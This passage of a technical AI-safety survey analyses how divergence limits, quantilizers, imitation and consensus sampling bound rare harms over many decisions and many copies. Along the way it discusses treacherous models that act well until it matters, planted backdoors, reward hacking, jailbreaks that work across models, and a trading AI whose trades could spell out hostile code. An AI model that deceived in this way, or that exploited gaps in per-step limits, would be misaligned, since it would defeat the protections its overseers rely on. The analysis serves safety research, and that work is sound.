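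Without an optimizer, the imitator has a weaker guarantee than one might expect. People decide whenever it asks, so an action's total probability can exceed the human probability by a factor of up to 1 + θ. In the merge example, if model A is true, the probability of merging at once rises from 0.90 to 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.94. Over a long run these factors multiply. The theorem that rare events stay rare has to allow for this, and its bound shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm. With the numbers above, the bound is uninformative unless people cause the event with a probability below roughly 10^(−1,600,000).

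### How many questions would it take?

Cohen had introduced the method to AI safety researchers in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), where critics focused on wrong models that behave well until it matters. A thousand such models, each erring at a different decision, could force a thousand questions. Cohen accepts that count but considers the situation far-fetched, because most wrong models would err early and the questions would then eliminate them in large batches.

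Paul Christiano replies that a competent treacherous model would very rarely reveal its treachery. He also thinks it could be shorter than the honest model. If models are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits would be unsurprising, and it would give the treacherous model 2^100 times the honest one's prior weight. The method is unworkable if the number of questions grows in proportion to that ratio. michaelcohen expects the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to predict what a person would do and also determine when to deviate. Christiano answers that a program can be longer than another program that generates it, so a part is not always simpler than the whole.

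Vanessa Kosoy sketches a rule under which the AI asks a question only when the leading prediction is ahead by less than the total weight malign models could have. Christiano agrees that this resolves how many questions the AI needs to ask when people always act the same way in the same situation, but only if malign models don't outweigh the true model by too much. Nobody in the exchange offers a way to estimate how much they outweigh it, though the result depends on it.

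No one can yet run the method on a large model, either. An ensemble of separately trained networks could stand in for the list of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. Networks trained on the same data may share a blind spot, and taking the minimum over them would not remove it.

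### References built from several models

Other researchers take minimums over models that they can build. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, want to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. They call a model near access-free if, for every such work, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under a safe model trained without that work. This ratio cap gives the usual guarantee that the probability of copying the work is at most 2^k times the safe model's. The safe model's probability should be tiny, because it could only produce the work by accident.

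Training a separate safe model for each work would be hopelessly expensive. So they split the data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models has never seen it. They then take the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output and rescale:

P(a) = min(Q₁(a), Q₂(a)) / Z

The combined model gives any output at most 1/Z times the probability that either original model gives it, where Z is one minus the total variation distance between the two originals. Suppose each original model recites a different memorised work half the time and otherwise writes ordinary text from the same distribution. Then Z is 0.5, and the combined model never recites either work and writes each ordinary text twice as often as either original does.

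Vyas and colleagues also offer a KL version, but its guarantee holds only if the log-ratio stays near its average. This condition excludes the rare extreme ratios that make KL weak. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can enable verbatim copying even under the strict version, and points out that the definition gives no guarantee over many prompts.

The approach suits harms that come from identifiable pieces of data, such as a memorised text or a planted backdoor that appears in only one half of the dataset. It is harder to apply to harms nobody specified. A harmful pattern found throughout the dataset ends up in both models, so their minimum keeps it.

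Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to models that may be malicious. The user has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output. It then calculates every model's probability for that output, and accepts with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k)

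If R rounds pass without an acceptance, it abstains.

In one round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average probability under the s safe models, and the algorithm doesn't need to know which models those are. So over R rounds, the risk of any kind of harm is at most R times the average risk of the safe models, even if nobody has defined the harm. A malicious model can make the algorithm abstain more often, but it can't push the risk above this limit.

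How often the algorithm abstains depends on overlap, the probability that the safe models share. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time after 10 rounds and at most 1% after 44. Even with 44 rounds, the risk is at most 10 times the safe average. This is because the risk can't exceed 1/Z times that average, where Z is the probability that one round succeeds, and Z is at least 10% here.

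Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, using two ordinary sources and a third that invisibly hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would leak a number a third of the time. Consensus sampling leaked none on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate still reaches 12%. The test was also easy, as its designers say. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the malicious source gave its own images probability one, which made them stand out.

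Independently trained language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with text length. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) avoids abstaining by falling back on one of the rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. Its safety proof makes this fallback rare by letting the number of rounds grow, but that also works only if the models overlap.

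The models can also be wrong together. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on a set of competition maths problems, but only 77% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. These are errors of knowledge, not attempts at harm, but they show that agreement between models can be much weaker evidence than independent confirmation. Kalai and colleagues raise a similar worry about jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, because some work on many models at once.

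### Is human behaviour a safe reference?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity go extinct if they had. An imitator that took control and let humanity go extinct would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell from a real person.

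Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. The most relevant here comes from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), which argues that a model trained to imitate human decisions will probably recover a planning process. As they reconstruct the argument, "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator may learn to plan better and more ruthlessly than people do. They reply that a learner capable of taking over the world could surely tell human planning from optimal planning, and that a model that predicts human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

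The theorem about Bayesian imitators relies on such cumbersome models, but it is compatible with the reassuring argument. These models can have far too little weight to matter when the system only imitates, but enough for an optimizer with a large KL budget to find them. The reassuring argument covers only the risk from plain imitation, not the risk from optimizing near an imitation.

The record of human behavior also has gaps. No human has been able to copy themselves a million times or think a thousand times faster than everyone else, so there are no data on what people would do in that position. A faithful imitator would have to extrapolate, and so would anyone judging whether its extrapolation was faithful.

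Ordinary mistakes raise a more immediate problem. Suppose an engineer makes 100 decisions a day and one in a million destroys important data. That is one disaster in about 40 working years, and most people would call the engineer reliable. A system that copied the engineer perfectly and made 10 million decisions a day would cause ten disasters a day.

Speed and scale can also change how much harm an action does. Every bound so far assumes that the same action does the same harm whoever performs it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda explicitly state a version of this assumption for their strongest results, which require the environment to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the person chose it. One investor who sells in a panic does little damage, but a million copies of that investor selling in the same second could crash the market. Human records also reflect the work of colleagues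 who catch mistakes before they spread. A system that acts faster than anyone can review loses that protection, even if a careful person would have taken each of the same actions.

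## Whether the guarantees survive many decisions

The guarantees so far mostly compare P with Q once. An agent that runs a database or trades shares makes thousands of choices, and its designer can limit each choice separately or limit the whole sequence. The same formulas apply either way, but a per-step limit that looks strict can allow almost anything over a long run.

### How the divergences combine

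Suppose an agent takes n actions in a row, each of which may depend on everything that has happened so far. If the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, the environment's probabilities cancel. The likelihood ratio of the whole sequence is then the product of the ratios at each step:

L = L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ

If no step's ratio ever exceeds B, the ratio for a sequence of n steps is at most Bⁿ, whether or not the steps are independent. Independence only ensures that some sequence has the largest ratio at every step.

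Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the KL divergence of the sequence is the sum of the steps' KL divergences. This is also exact without independence if we average each step's KL over the histories the policy produces. A large departure from the reference therefore adds little to the total if it happens only in a history the policy rarely reaches.

One plus the chi-square divergence is the average of L² under the reference. When the steps are independent under both distributions, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

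1 + χ² = (1 + χ₁²) · (1 + χ₂²) · … · (1 + χₙ²)

Without independence this equation can fail, but an upper bound still holds. If each step's chi-square divergence is at most c after every possible history, then one plus the total divergence over n steps is at most (1 + c)ⁿ. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) notes that, in general, combining Rényi divergences across steps requires a worst case over histories, while combining KL divergences requires only an average.

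Small allowances grow quickly. The table shows the effect of 1,000 decisions on the catastrophe that the reference causes once in a million runs.

| Limit at each step | Limit after 1,000 steps | Highest probability the total allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 1.01 | Ratio at most about 21,000 | 0.021 |
| Chi-square at most 0.01 | Chi-square at most about 21,000 | 0.14 |
| KL at most 0.00995 nats | KL at most 9.95 nats | 0.76 |

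A ratio cap can grow this fast because it limits how much more likely an action can become, but not how much less likely. Suppose people check their backups in about 1% of decisions, and an agent never does. No other action becomes more than 1.01 times as likely, so the agent stays within the cap. But people would go 1,000 decisions without a check only about once in 21,000 runs, while the agent does so in every run.

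The guarantee over many decisions is much stronger if the likelihood ratio has a floor as well as a cap. The evidence comes from differential privacy, which limits what a published computation can reveal about any one person. It requires the computation's outputs to have nearly the same probabilities with and without that person's data, which bounds the ratio in both directions. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) shows that if every ratio lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, the Rényi divergence of order α is at most αε²/2, which is much less than ε when ε is small. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) confirms that such limits add up over steps even when each step depends on earlier results. If each of the 1,000 decisions has ratios between 1/1.01 and 1.01, Bun and Steinke's formulas limit the catastrophe's probability to 0.0000065, compared with 0.021 for the cap alone.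 This result doesn't apply to quantilizers, because they give most actions a probability of zero.

### Six aggressive choices

Suppose a human trader makes six independent decisions, with a one in ten chance of choosing an aggressive option each time. The trader is ruined only if all six choices are aggressive, which happens once in a million runs. The proxy reward is higher for aggressive choices.

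A quantilizer that takes the top tenth at each step chooses the aggressive option every time, so ruin is certain. Each step stays within the tenfold cap, but over six steps the caps multiply to a factor of one million. A tenfold cap on the whole sequence keeps the probability of ruin to at most one in 100,000.

The next table compares three ways of applying a limit. The middle column shows the total allowance divided evenly across steps, which limits each step to a ratio of 1.47, a chi-square of 0.47 or a KL of 0.38 nats.

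| Limit | Probability of ruin, limit on the whole sequence | Same total, divided evenly | Full limit at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Chi-square at most 9 | 0.0030 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| KL at most 2.30 nats | 0.20 | 0.007 | 1 |

Under a total KL limit, a policy can follow the ruinous sequence a fifth of the time and otherwise behave almost like the trader. Giving each step its own share of the limit prevents this, because the policy must then stay close to the trader even in the middle of a run of aggressive choices.

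If the trader gets nervous after five aggressive choices and makes the sixth only 1% of the time, a quantilizer that sees this history makes it 10% of the time. The quantilizer's chance of ruin falls to 10%, but the trader's own chance falls to one in ten million, so ruin is still a million times more likely under the quantilizer. The per-step cap therefore allows the same millionfold increase whether or not the trader's choices are independent.

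Dividing the ratio cap's allowance evenly across the steps is safe but more restrictive than necessary. It limits the policy to an average of 0.9 aggressive choices per run, while a quantilizer that ranks whole six-step plans and samples from the top tenth averages 2.2 with the same worst-case probability of ruin.

The same distinction applies to best-of-N sampling. If an agent draws ten complete plans and follows the best, the probability of ruin is about one in 100,000. If it draws ten options at each step and takes the best, it acts aggressively 65% of the time and is ruined in 7.6% of runs. Drawing several complete outputs is easy when they are texts, but an agent acting in the world can't carry out ten courses of action and then undo nine of them.

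The agent can instead keep a running account, starting with an allowance of, say, 10. At each step it may use any action probabilities whose ratios to the trader's stay within the allowance, and it then divides the allowance by the ratio for the action it took. If it makes the first aggressive choice with certainty, the allowance falls to 1 and it has to copy the trader for the other five steps. The probability of ruin is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) proves that a similar account works for Rényi divergences. The amount counted at each step may depend on earlier events, as long as the total never exceeds a fixed limit.

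Carey also treats each complete policy as one action, which lets him apply his theorems to multi-step tasks. But training a network by imitation, as he did, can lose the protection again. A network trained on the top tenth of the six-step plans, without its own earlier choices as input, would learn to act aggressively with 36% probability at each step. It would cause ruin in 0.22% of runs, more than 2,000 times the human rate.

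KL is the easiest divergence to budget over a long sequence, because the contributions from each step add up exactly to the total, with no need to take a worst case over histories. This advantage makes divergence easier to track, but a fixed KL budget can still allow a bad strategy in a longer episode, as Cohen and colleagues found when they doubled the length of their agent's conversations. When harm depends on a combination of actions, the example favours a ratio cap, but only if the cap covers the whole combination.

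### Taylor's warning about repeated games

According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. She also notes that quantilizing each decision separately is safe when the decisions are independent and the total harm is the sum of a separate harm from each. Each decision's expected harm is then at most 1/q times the reference's, so the same bound holds for the total, no matter how many decisions there are. A customer-service agent whose mistakes each cost one customer some money might meet these conditions.

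Her example of a case that doesn't fit is deliberately far-fetched. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and its reference does each half the time. Another computer records the purchases and sales as ones and zeros, and runs the resulting file as a program after a million trades. If the AI's trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, each trade is at most twice as likely as under the reference, but the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

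Taylor thinks quantilizing decisions independently is usually not dangerous, and a quantilizer following an ordinary proxy would not tend to write such a program. She wanted a condition on harm that would allow independent quantilization in ordinary cases but rule out the coded program. Assuming that harms add up is too weak, because it allows both. Requiring protection against every possible harm is very strict, because it rules out even a modest per-step cap once there are enough steps.

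### Penalties attached to states

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control uses an assumption between these two. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Every state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. Rewards and penalties add up over time, with later steps counting for less. The designer assumes only that the penalty's discounted average is at most 1 under the reference policy.

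A policy is quantilal if it maximises the worst case, over all such penalties, of its average reward minus η times its average penalty, where η is a positive weight. Write Z_P(s) and Z_Q(s) for the discounted shares of time that the policy and the reference spend in state s (their occupancy measures). An adversary does most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state where the policy's share has grown by the largest factor. The worst case is therefore

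E_{Z_P}[R] − η · max over s of Z_P(s)/Z_Q(s)

This is the guaranteed value of an ordinary quantilizer, except that time spent in each state replaces the probability of each action. The solution is no longer a simple sample from the top tenth of states, because an agent has to pass through some states to reach others.

Kosoy's results imply that planning with this guarantee is not fundamentally harder than planning without it. With ordinary geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, some quantilal policy is stationary, meaning its action probabilities depend only on the current state. This policy generally has to randomise, whereas an ordinary optimal policy can always pick one action per state. Linear programming calculates the guaranteed value in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and a search based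 on the same method finds the policy.

In the six-step example, the state could record how many aggressive choices the agent has made. Ruin is then a state, and keeping every ratio of times at or below 10 limits its probability to one in 100,000. If the state records only the current decision, no penalty on states can represent ruin, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The trading AI would need a separate state for every possible file. That makes 2^1,000,000 states, which is too many even for an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states.

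Quantilal control strengthens the case for capping ratios in tasks where designers know what the state must include. But designers may not know which parts of the history matter for harms nobody has thought of.

### Choosing at random between whole policies

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study long tasks in which an agent observes the wrong reward in some states. For example, a robot's sensor might short-circuit in the shower and report the maximum reward. The paper assumes a limit on how many states are corrupt in this way, instead of low average harm under trusted behaviour.

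In the simplest case, the agent can stay in any state it likes. It explores, lists every state whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If a fraction f of the states is corrupt and high rewards are common enough, the best threshold limits the average loss to 1 − (1 − √f)², where the maximum reward is 1. With f = 0.1%, the average loss is at most about 0.06.

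When a task requires the agent to keep moving, picking at random from the high-scoring policies gives little protection. There may be thousands of ways to enter and leave the shower, all scoring well because of the same faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore choose policies that draw their reward from different states. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends there, multiplied by the observed reward. Each eligible policy gets its own set of states, with no overlap between sets, and every state in a set must contribute at least an equal share of δ. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets combined and follows the policy whose set contains it.

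A policy that depends on many states is then more likely to be chosen, and it can lose only part of its reward to a few corrupt ones. If at most m states are corrupt and the sets contain M states in total, the average loss is at most

1 − δ · (1 − m/M)

This limit can be very weak. An agent that spends 80% of its time travelling between rewarding places can't have δ above 0.2, so the bound on its loss is never below 0.8. Everitt and colleagues also say their general agent is unsuitable for practical use because it has to estimate the value of every stationary policy.

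In a test of the simple version on a small grid, one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and up to four good tiles were each worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard reinforcement learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.009, while quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because each agent commits to one tile and stays with it even if it is a bad one. But committing helps when a single visit to a bad state would be disastrous, because an agent that kept drawing new tiles would eventually land on the bad one.

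This work supports limiting whole policies rather than single actions. But its reference is a uniform choice among states, not the behavior of anyone with a good record, so the guarantee depends on corrupt states being rare in the world.

### Anchoring each model to the last one

Training can also happen in rounds, with each new model held close to the previous one. If every round has a tenfold ratio cap, six rounds can multiply an outcome's original probability by a million, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe can become certain. The guarantee fails sooner with the other divergences. With a chi-square limit of 9 per round, the worst-case probability of the same catastrophe is 0.003 after one round, 0.17 after two and 1 after three. With a KL limit of 2.30 nats per round, it is 0.20 after one round and 1 after two.

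Developers still mostly keep the reference fixed. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), it is typically a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also gives the instruction-tuned model as the usual choice, but says an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can be used instead.

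Some training reports describe replacing the reference deliberately. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs. As training went on, the KL term began to dominate the objective and the updates shrank, so the researchers reset the reference to a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. They kept a KL penalty because it made training more stable, but the resets let the model move further from where it began.

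Regular resets can improve results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared them with a fixed KL penalty on a summarisation task, using a separate reward model as the judge. Resets raised the win rate from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and did better for three of the four models tested. Lowering the penalty weight did not match the resets, although in theory it leads to the same optimum. On a second dataset, resets beat the fixed penalty for only one of three model sizes.

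In image generation, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that updating its "old model" faster sped up training but made the KL divergence highly unstable, and that large KL values usually came with severe reward hacking. The method also penalizes distance from the initial model. Strengthening this penalty slowed training but typically produced better-looking images.

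None of these experiments measured rare harms, and average quality can improve while the original guarantee disappears. A designer can preserve the guarantee by keeping the original model and limiting the total ratio against it, even if each round uses a different reference for stability. Alternatively, the designer can treat each new model as a new reference and test it again. About 300,000 decisions without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, that the new reference's catastrophe rate is below one in 100,000. Capping the next model's ratio against it at ten would then guarantee a rate below one in 10,000. Without such tests, the next round can amplify any harmful behaviour the new reference has learned. Retraining therefore supports the position that the reference comes first.

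### Many copies at once

Running many copies of a model at once raises the same problem as taking many steps in sequence. If 1,000 copies each have a tenfold cap, the cap on their combined behaviour is 10^1,000. Harms that add up across copies stay within ten times what 1,000 people would cause, but harms that require many copies to act together aren't held to that limit.

Suppose 1,000 investors each have a 1% chance of selling in a panic on a given day, independently, and the market crashes if at least 50 sell. The chance of a crash is about one in 10^19. If 1,000 trading agents under a tenfold cap replace the investors, each agent may sell with a probability of up to 10%. If they all reach that limit, about 100 sell on a typical day and a crash is almost certain. This can happen even if the agents don't communicate or intend a crash.

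Correlation can cause a crash even if no agent departs from human behaviour. If each copy sells on 1% of days, as often as a person does, but all the copies misread the same headlines and sell on the same days, the market crashes on 1% of days. Each copy's selling rate has zero divergence from the reference on every measure, so no check on individual selling rates can detect the problem.

A tenfold cap on the copies' joint behaviour would keep the chance of a crash at about one in 10^18, but it requires a reference for how 1,000 people behave together. Multiplying individual probabilities assumes that people act independently, and real investors often panic at the same news. If the reference wrongly assumes independence, the guarantee of one in 10^18 is wrong. A cap on joint behaviour is therefore better when there are many copies, but only after someone has built a reference from records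 of how groups behave.

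## How much usefulness each ball gives up

A limit on the joint behaviour of many copies, or on a whole sequence of decisions, also limits how far the system can improve on the people it is modelled on. Finding the highest proxy reward inside a ball is the same mathematical problem as finding the worst harm, with the reward in place of the cost, so the earlier formulas also give the most a designer can gain. The three balls differ far less for ordinary gains than for rare harms.

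### The largest gain in proxy reward

Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under a ratio cap of 10, the best policy is the quantilizer that samples from the top tenth. The average of this distribution above a threshold is its density at the threshold divided by the probability of exceeding it. The top tenth starts at 1.28, where the density is 0.1755, so the quantilizer's average reward is 0.1755/0.1 = 1.75.

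In the chi-square ball of radius 9, the best likelihood ratio L is zero below some threshold c and rises linearly above it. Under the reference, L must average 1 and L² must average 10, which determines c and the slope. Solving numerically gives c = 0.95 and an average reward of 1.87. The simpler bound, the standard deviation times the square root of the radius, is 3, but reaching it would require negative probabilities.

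In the KL ball, the earlier bound for normally distributed harm also applies to the reward and gives √(2 × 2.30) = 2.15. The best policy reaches this bound by shifting the normal distribution up without changing its width. Mroueh points out that this kind of limit comes from the tail of the reward under the reference, so a better training algorithm can't raise it.

The table repeats the calculation for larger balls, again nested so that every policy under the cap also satisfies the other two limits.

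| Ratio cap | Chi-square limit | KL limit (nats) | Largest gain, ratio cap | Largest gain, chi-square | Largest gain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 1.87 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.61 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 6.91 | 3.37 | 3.44 | 3.72 |

In the first row, capping gives up less than a fifth of the gain available in the KL ball, and in the other rows the gap stays below 0.4 standard deviations. A designer who wants the KL ball's full gain of 2.15 can raise the cap to about 24.5. The one-in-a-million catastrophe then has at most a one in 41,000 chance of happening, whereas the KL ball allows 20%.

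These are upper limits on the proxy, and actual results can fall well short of them. Best-of-10 sampling also satisfies a cap of 10, but its average gain is 1.54. Carey's trained quantilizers beat plain imitation on the true goal in only one of three tasks.

The limit gives up more usefulness when it covers a long sequence. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent decisions, each with a normally distributed proxy reward with standard deviation 1. The summed reward has a standard deviation of 10, so a cap of 10 on the whole sequence allows a total gain of 17.5, or 0.175 per decision. A cap of 10 at each step would allow a total gain of 175, but it would also let some sequences become 10^100 times as likely. The KL ball has the same problem, since a limit of 2.30 nats on the whole sequence allows a total gain of 21.5.

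The balls' similarity also depends on the proxy reward being normally distributed. If it instead follows the earlier Pareto distribution with tail index 3, the largest gain is 1.73 under the cap, 2.57 in the chi-square ball, and unlimited in the KL ball. Zhang and colleagues find a similar split for tails that are heavier than exponential but lighter than a power law, where the gain from best-of-N is bounded by a power of log N but a KL limit can permit unlimited gains. The larger gains are useful only if the proxy is still accurate for the most extreme outputs, which it isn't in catastrophic Goodhart.

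### A rare brilliant action and a rare disaster

A ball gives up the most usefulness when the valuable action is one the reference almost never takes. jessicata gives the example of a human and an AI that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way a human does. The AI learns to imitate how the human fills in the grid, but because it can't follow the human's reasoning, its imitation usually gets the puzzle wrong. If that imitation is the reference, a quantilizer will rarely solve the puzzle either, even though the AI could solve it on its own. A penalty on Rényi divergence of finite order can let the AI solve it, but gives little guarantee that it does so in a humanlike way.

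Suppose the imitation solves the puzzle once in 10,000 attempts. The policy can then solve it at most 0.1% of the time under a ratio cap of 10, 3% in the chi-square ball of radius 9 and 32% in the KL ball of radius 2.30. These percentages are also the maximum probabilities of a catastrophe that the reference causes once in 10,000 decisions. To solve the puzzle every time, the policy needs a cap of 10,000, a chi-square limit of 9,999 or a KL limit of 9.21 nats. The probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe could then reach 1% under the cap, 10% in the chi-square ball and 71% in the KL ball.

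The figures match because a divergence depends only on the probabilities that P and Q give to each action. If two actions are equally likely under the reference, swapping their probabilities under the policy leaves every divergence unchanged. So any ball that lets the policy raise the probability of a rare brilliant action also lets it raise the probability of an equally rare disaster by the same amount. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as the proxy reward or the judgment of a person who looks at the proposed action before the system takes it.

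*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result for models trained against automatic checks, such as software tests. It assumes that the check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If two worlds differ only in which accepted answers are correct, the check gives the same results in both, so training produces the same record. Any update that makes accepted wrong answers rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other. Therefore, no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. This includes regularisation, because it uses only the policy and the check.

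This result is consistent with the guarantee of a ratio cap, which bounds how much more common errors can become but doesn't ensure that they become rarer. Moya and colleagues overcome the limit by adding audits, which reveal whether some accepted answers are correct. Their correction uses the audits to push probability from errors towards correct answers, and it works as long as this push is stronger than the check's pressure towards errors. In their language-model experiment, the check's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall.

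### What this means for superhuman performance

A cap limits rare good actions as well as rare bad ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the program's Move 37 in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had a one in 10,000 chance of being used, and it helped win the game. With human play as the reference, a cap of 10 would have let the program choose it at most once in 1,000 such positions. This protection would be pointless in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and a bad move can do no worse than lose a game. Whether to use a cap is a harder choice for a system that proposes chemical reactions, where a procedure that chemists suggest once in 10,000 times might be a breakthrough or cause an explosion.

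Some kinds of superhuman performance need little or no divergence from the reference. A system that copies people exactly can still work faster, more cheaply and without getting tired. On a single task, a cap of 10 also lets it consistently perform as well as a person does on the best tenth of their attempts. More broadly, MIRI notes that agents that look for good but not maximal strategies are less likely to find extraordinary ones, which reduces both the benefits and the risks of AI systems smarter than humans.

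A designer who needs actions that people never or almost never take would do better to change the reference, for example by recording what experts do with more time and better tools. Those experts would take some of the valuable actions more often, so a modest cap would be enough.

Some evidence suggests that staying near a fixed reference also lowers quality in ordinary training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers kept the original reference but divided the KL penalty's weight by 2 in the second round, 3 in the third, and so on. This worked notably better than a constant weight, but replacing the reference each round worked better still. The paper suggests that a new reference, unlike a weaker penalty, keeps the policy in the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round.

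### Setting the radius from a tolerable harm

A designer can choose the radius by working backwards. Let h be the probability that the reference causes some harm, and H the highest probability the designer will tolerate. The largest limits that keep every policy in the ball at or below H are

ratio cap: H/h

chi-square: (H − h)² / (h · (1 − h))

KL: H · log(H/h) + (1 − H) · log((1 − H)/(1 − h))

Suppose human agents give a seriously wrong answer 5% of the time, and the designer will accept 10%. The cap is then 2, the chi-square limit is 0.053 and the KL limit is 0.021 nats. With a normally distributed proxy, the largest gain is 0.80 standard deviations under the cap, 0.23 under the chi-square limit and 0.20 under the KL limit. So the cap allows the most improvement even when the harm is fairly common. At this rate, 1,000 recorded answers would also be enough to estimate h to within about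 1.4 percentage points.

For rare harms, the estimate is much weaker. If the true rate is h, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent decisions is (1 − h)^n, or about exp(−nh). This falls to 5% when nh is about 3, so after n decisions without harm, a designer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n, the rule of thumb used earlier. The next table uses this limit as h and sets H to one in 100,000. The gains are in standard deviations of a normally distributed proxy.

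| Decisions without a catastrophe | Upper limit on h | Ratio cap | Gain, ratio cap | Gain, chi-square | Gain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3.3 | 1.16 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 1.75 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 2.67 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

When the balls must all give the same protection, the chi-square and KL balls let the policy do almost nothing beyond imitating the reference. The cap leaves plenty of room to depart from it, but requires a record of three million decisions, which would take an engineer making 100 a day about 120 working years. With fewer than 300,000 clean decisions, even copying the reference exactly would not meet the target with 95% confidence.

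Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues for setting a likelihood-ratio threshold from data, runs into the same difficulty. It counts the next, unseen case as if it had the worst possible loss, with the largest weight the policy could give it. If the losses run from 0 to 1 and none of the n recorded cases had any loss, the condition is roughly

cap / (n + cap) ≤ tolerable average loss

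With 10,000 clean records and a tolerance of one in 1,000, the conformal method gives a cap of about 10, while the 3/n rule gives 3.3. The conformal cap is higher because its guarantee holds on average over possible sets of records, while the 3/n rule's guarantee holds with 95% confidence for the particular set the designer has. Even with the conformal method, a cap of 10 requires about a million records when the tolerance is one in 100,000.

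Under the theorem behind the method, the average loss can also exceed the tolerance by up to about ε, where ε measures the typical relative change in the chosen threshold when one record is replaced. This is harmless for common losses, but if the tolerance is one in 100,000, an ε of 0.1% allows an excess of a hundred times the tolerance, so the designer would have to aim for a much stricter level.

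When nobody has thought of a harm, the best evidence a designer can have is that the record contains no noticeable disasters. That evidence applies only to situations like the recorded ones.

### Judging a policy by its regret

A strict guarantee allows only small gains, partly because it must hold for the worst possible policy or cost, which may be nothing like the actual one. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that judging a policy by its worst-case value makes it too cautious. They propose judging it by its worst-case regret, the largest amount by which some other policy could have beaten it.

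Their uncertainty set contains reward functions, whereas the balls discussed so far contain policies. They measure distance between distributions of rewards by how far the rewards have to move (the Wasserstein distance). For a single prompt, this reduces to a simple rule. An adversary may change the proxy rewards of the possible answers by a total of at most δ. If s is the changed reward, the method picks the policy that solves

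min over P, max over s, of (best answer's reward under s) − E_P[s]

The adversary does the most damage by spending the whole budget on one answer, raising the reward of an answer that scores well but the policy seldom gives. The best policy limits this damage by giving some probability to the strongest alternatives. Wang and colleagues call this water-filling, because a larger budget lowers a threshold, so more answers receive probability, one at a time.

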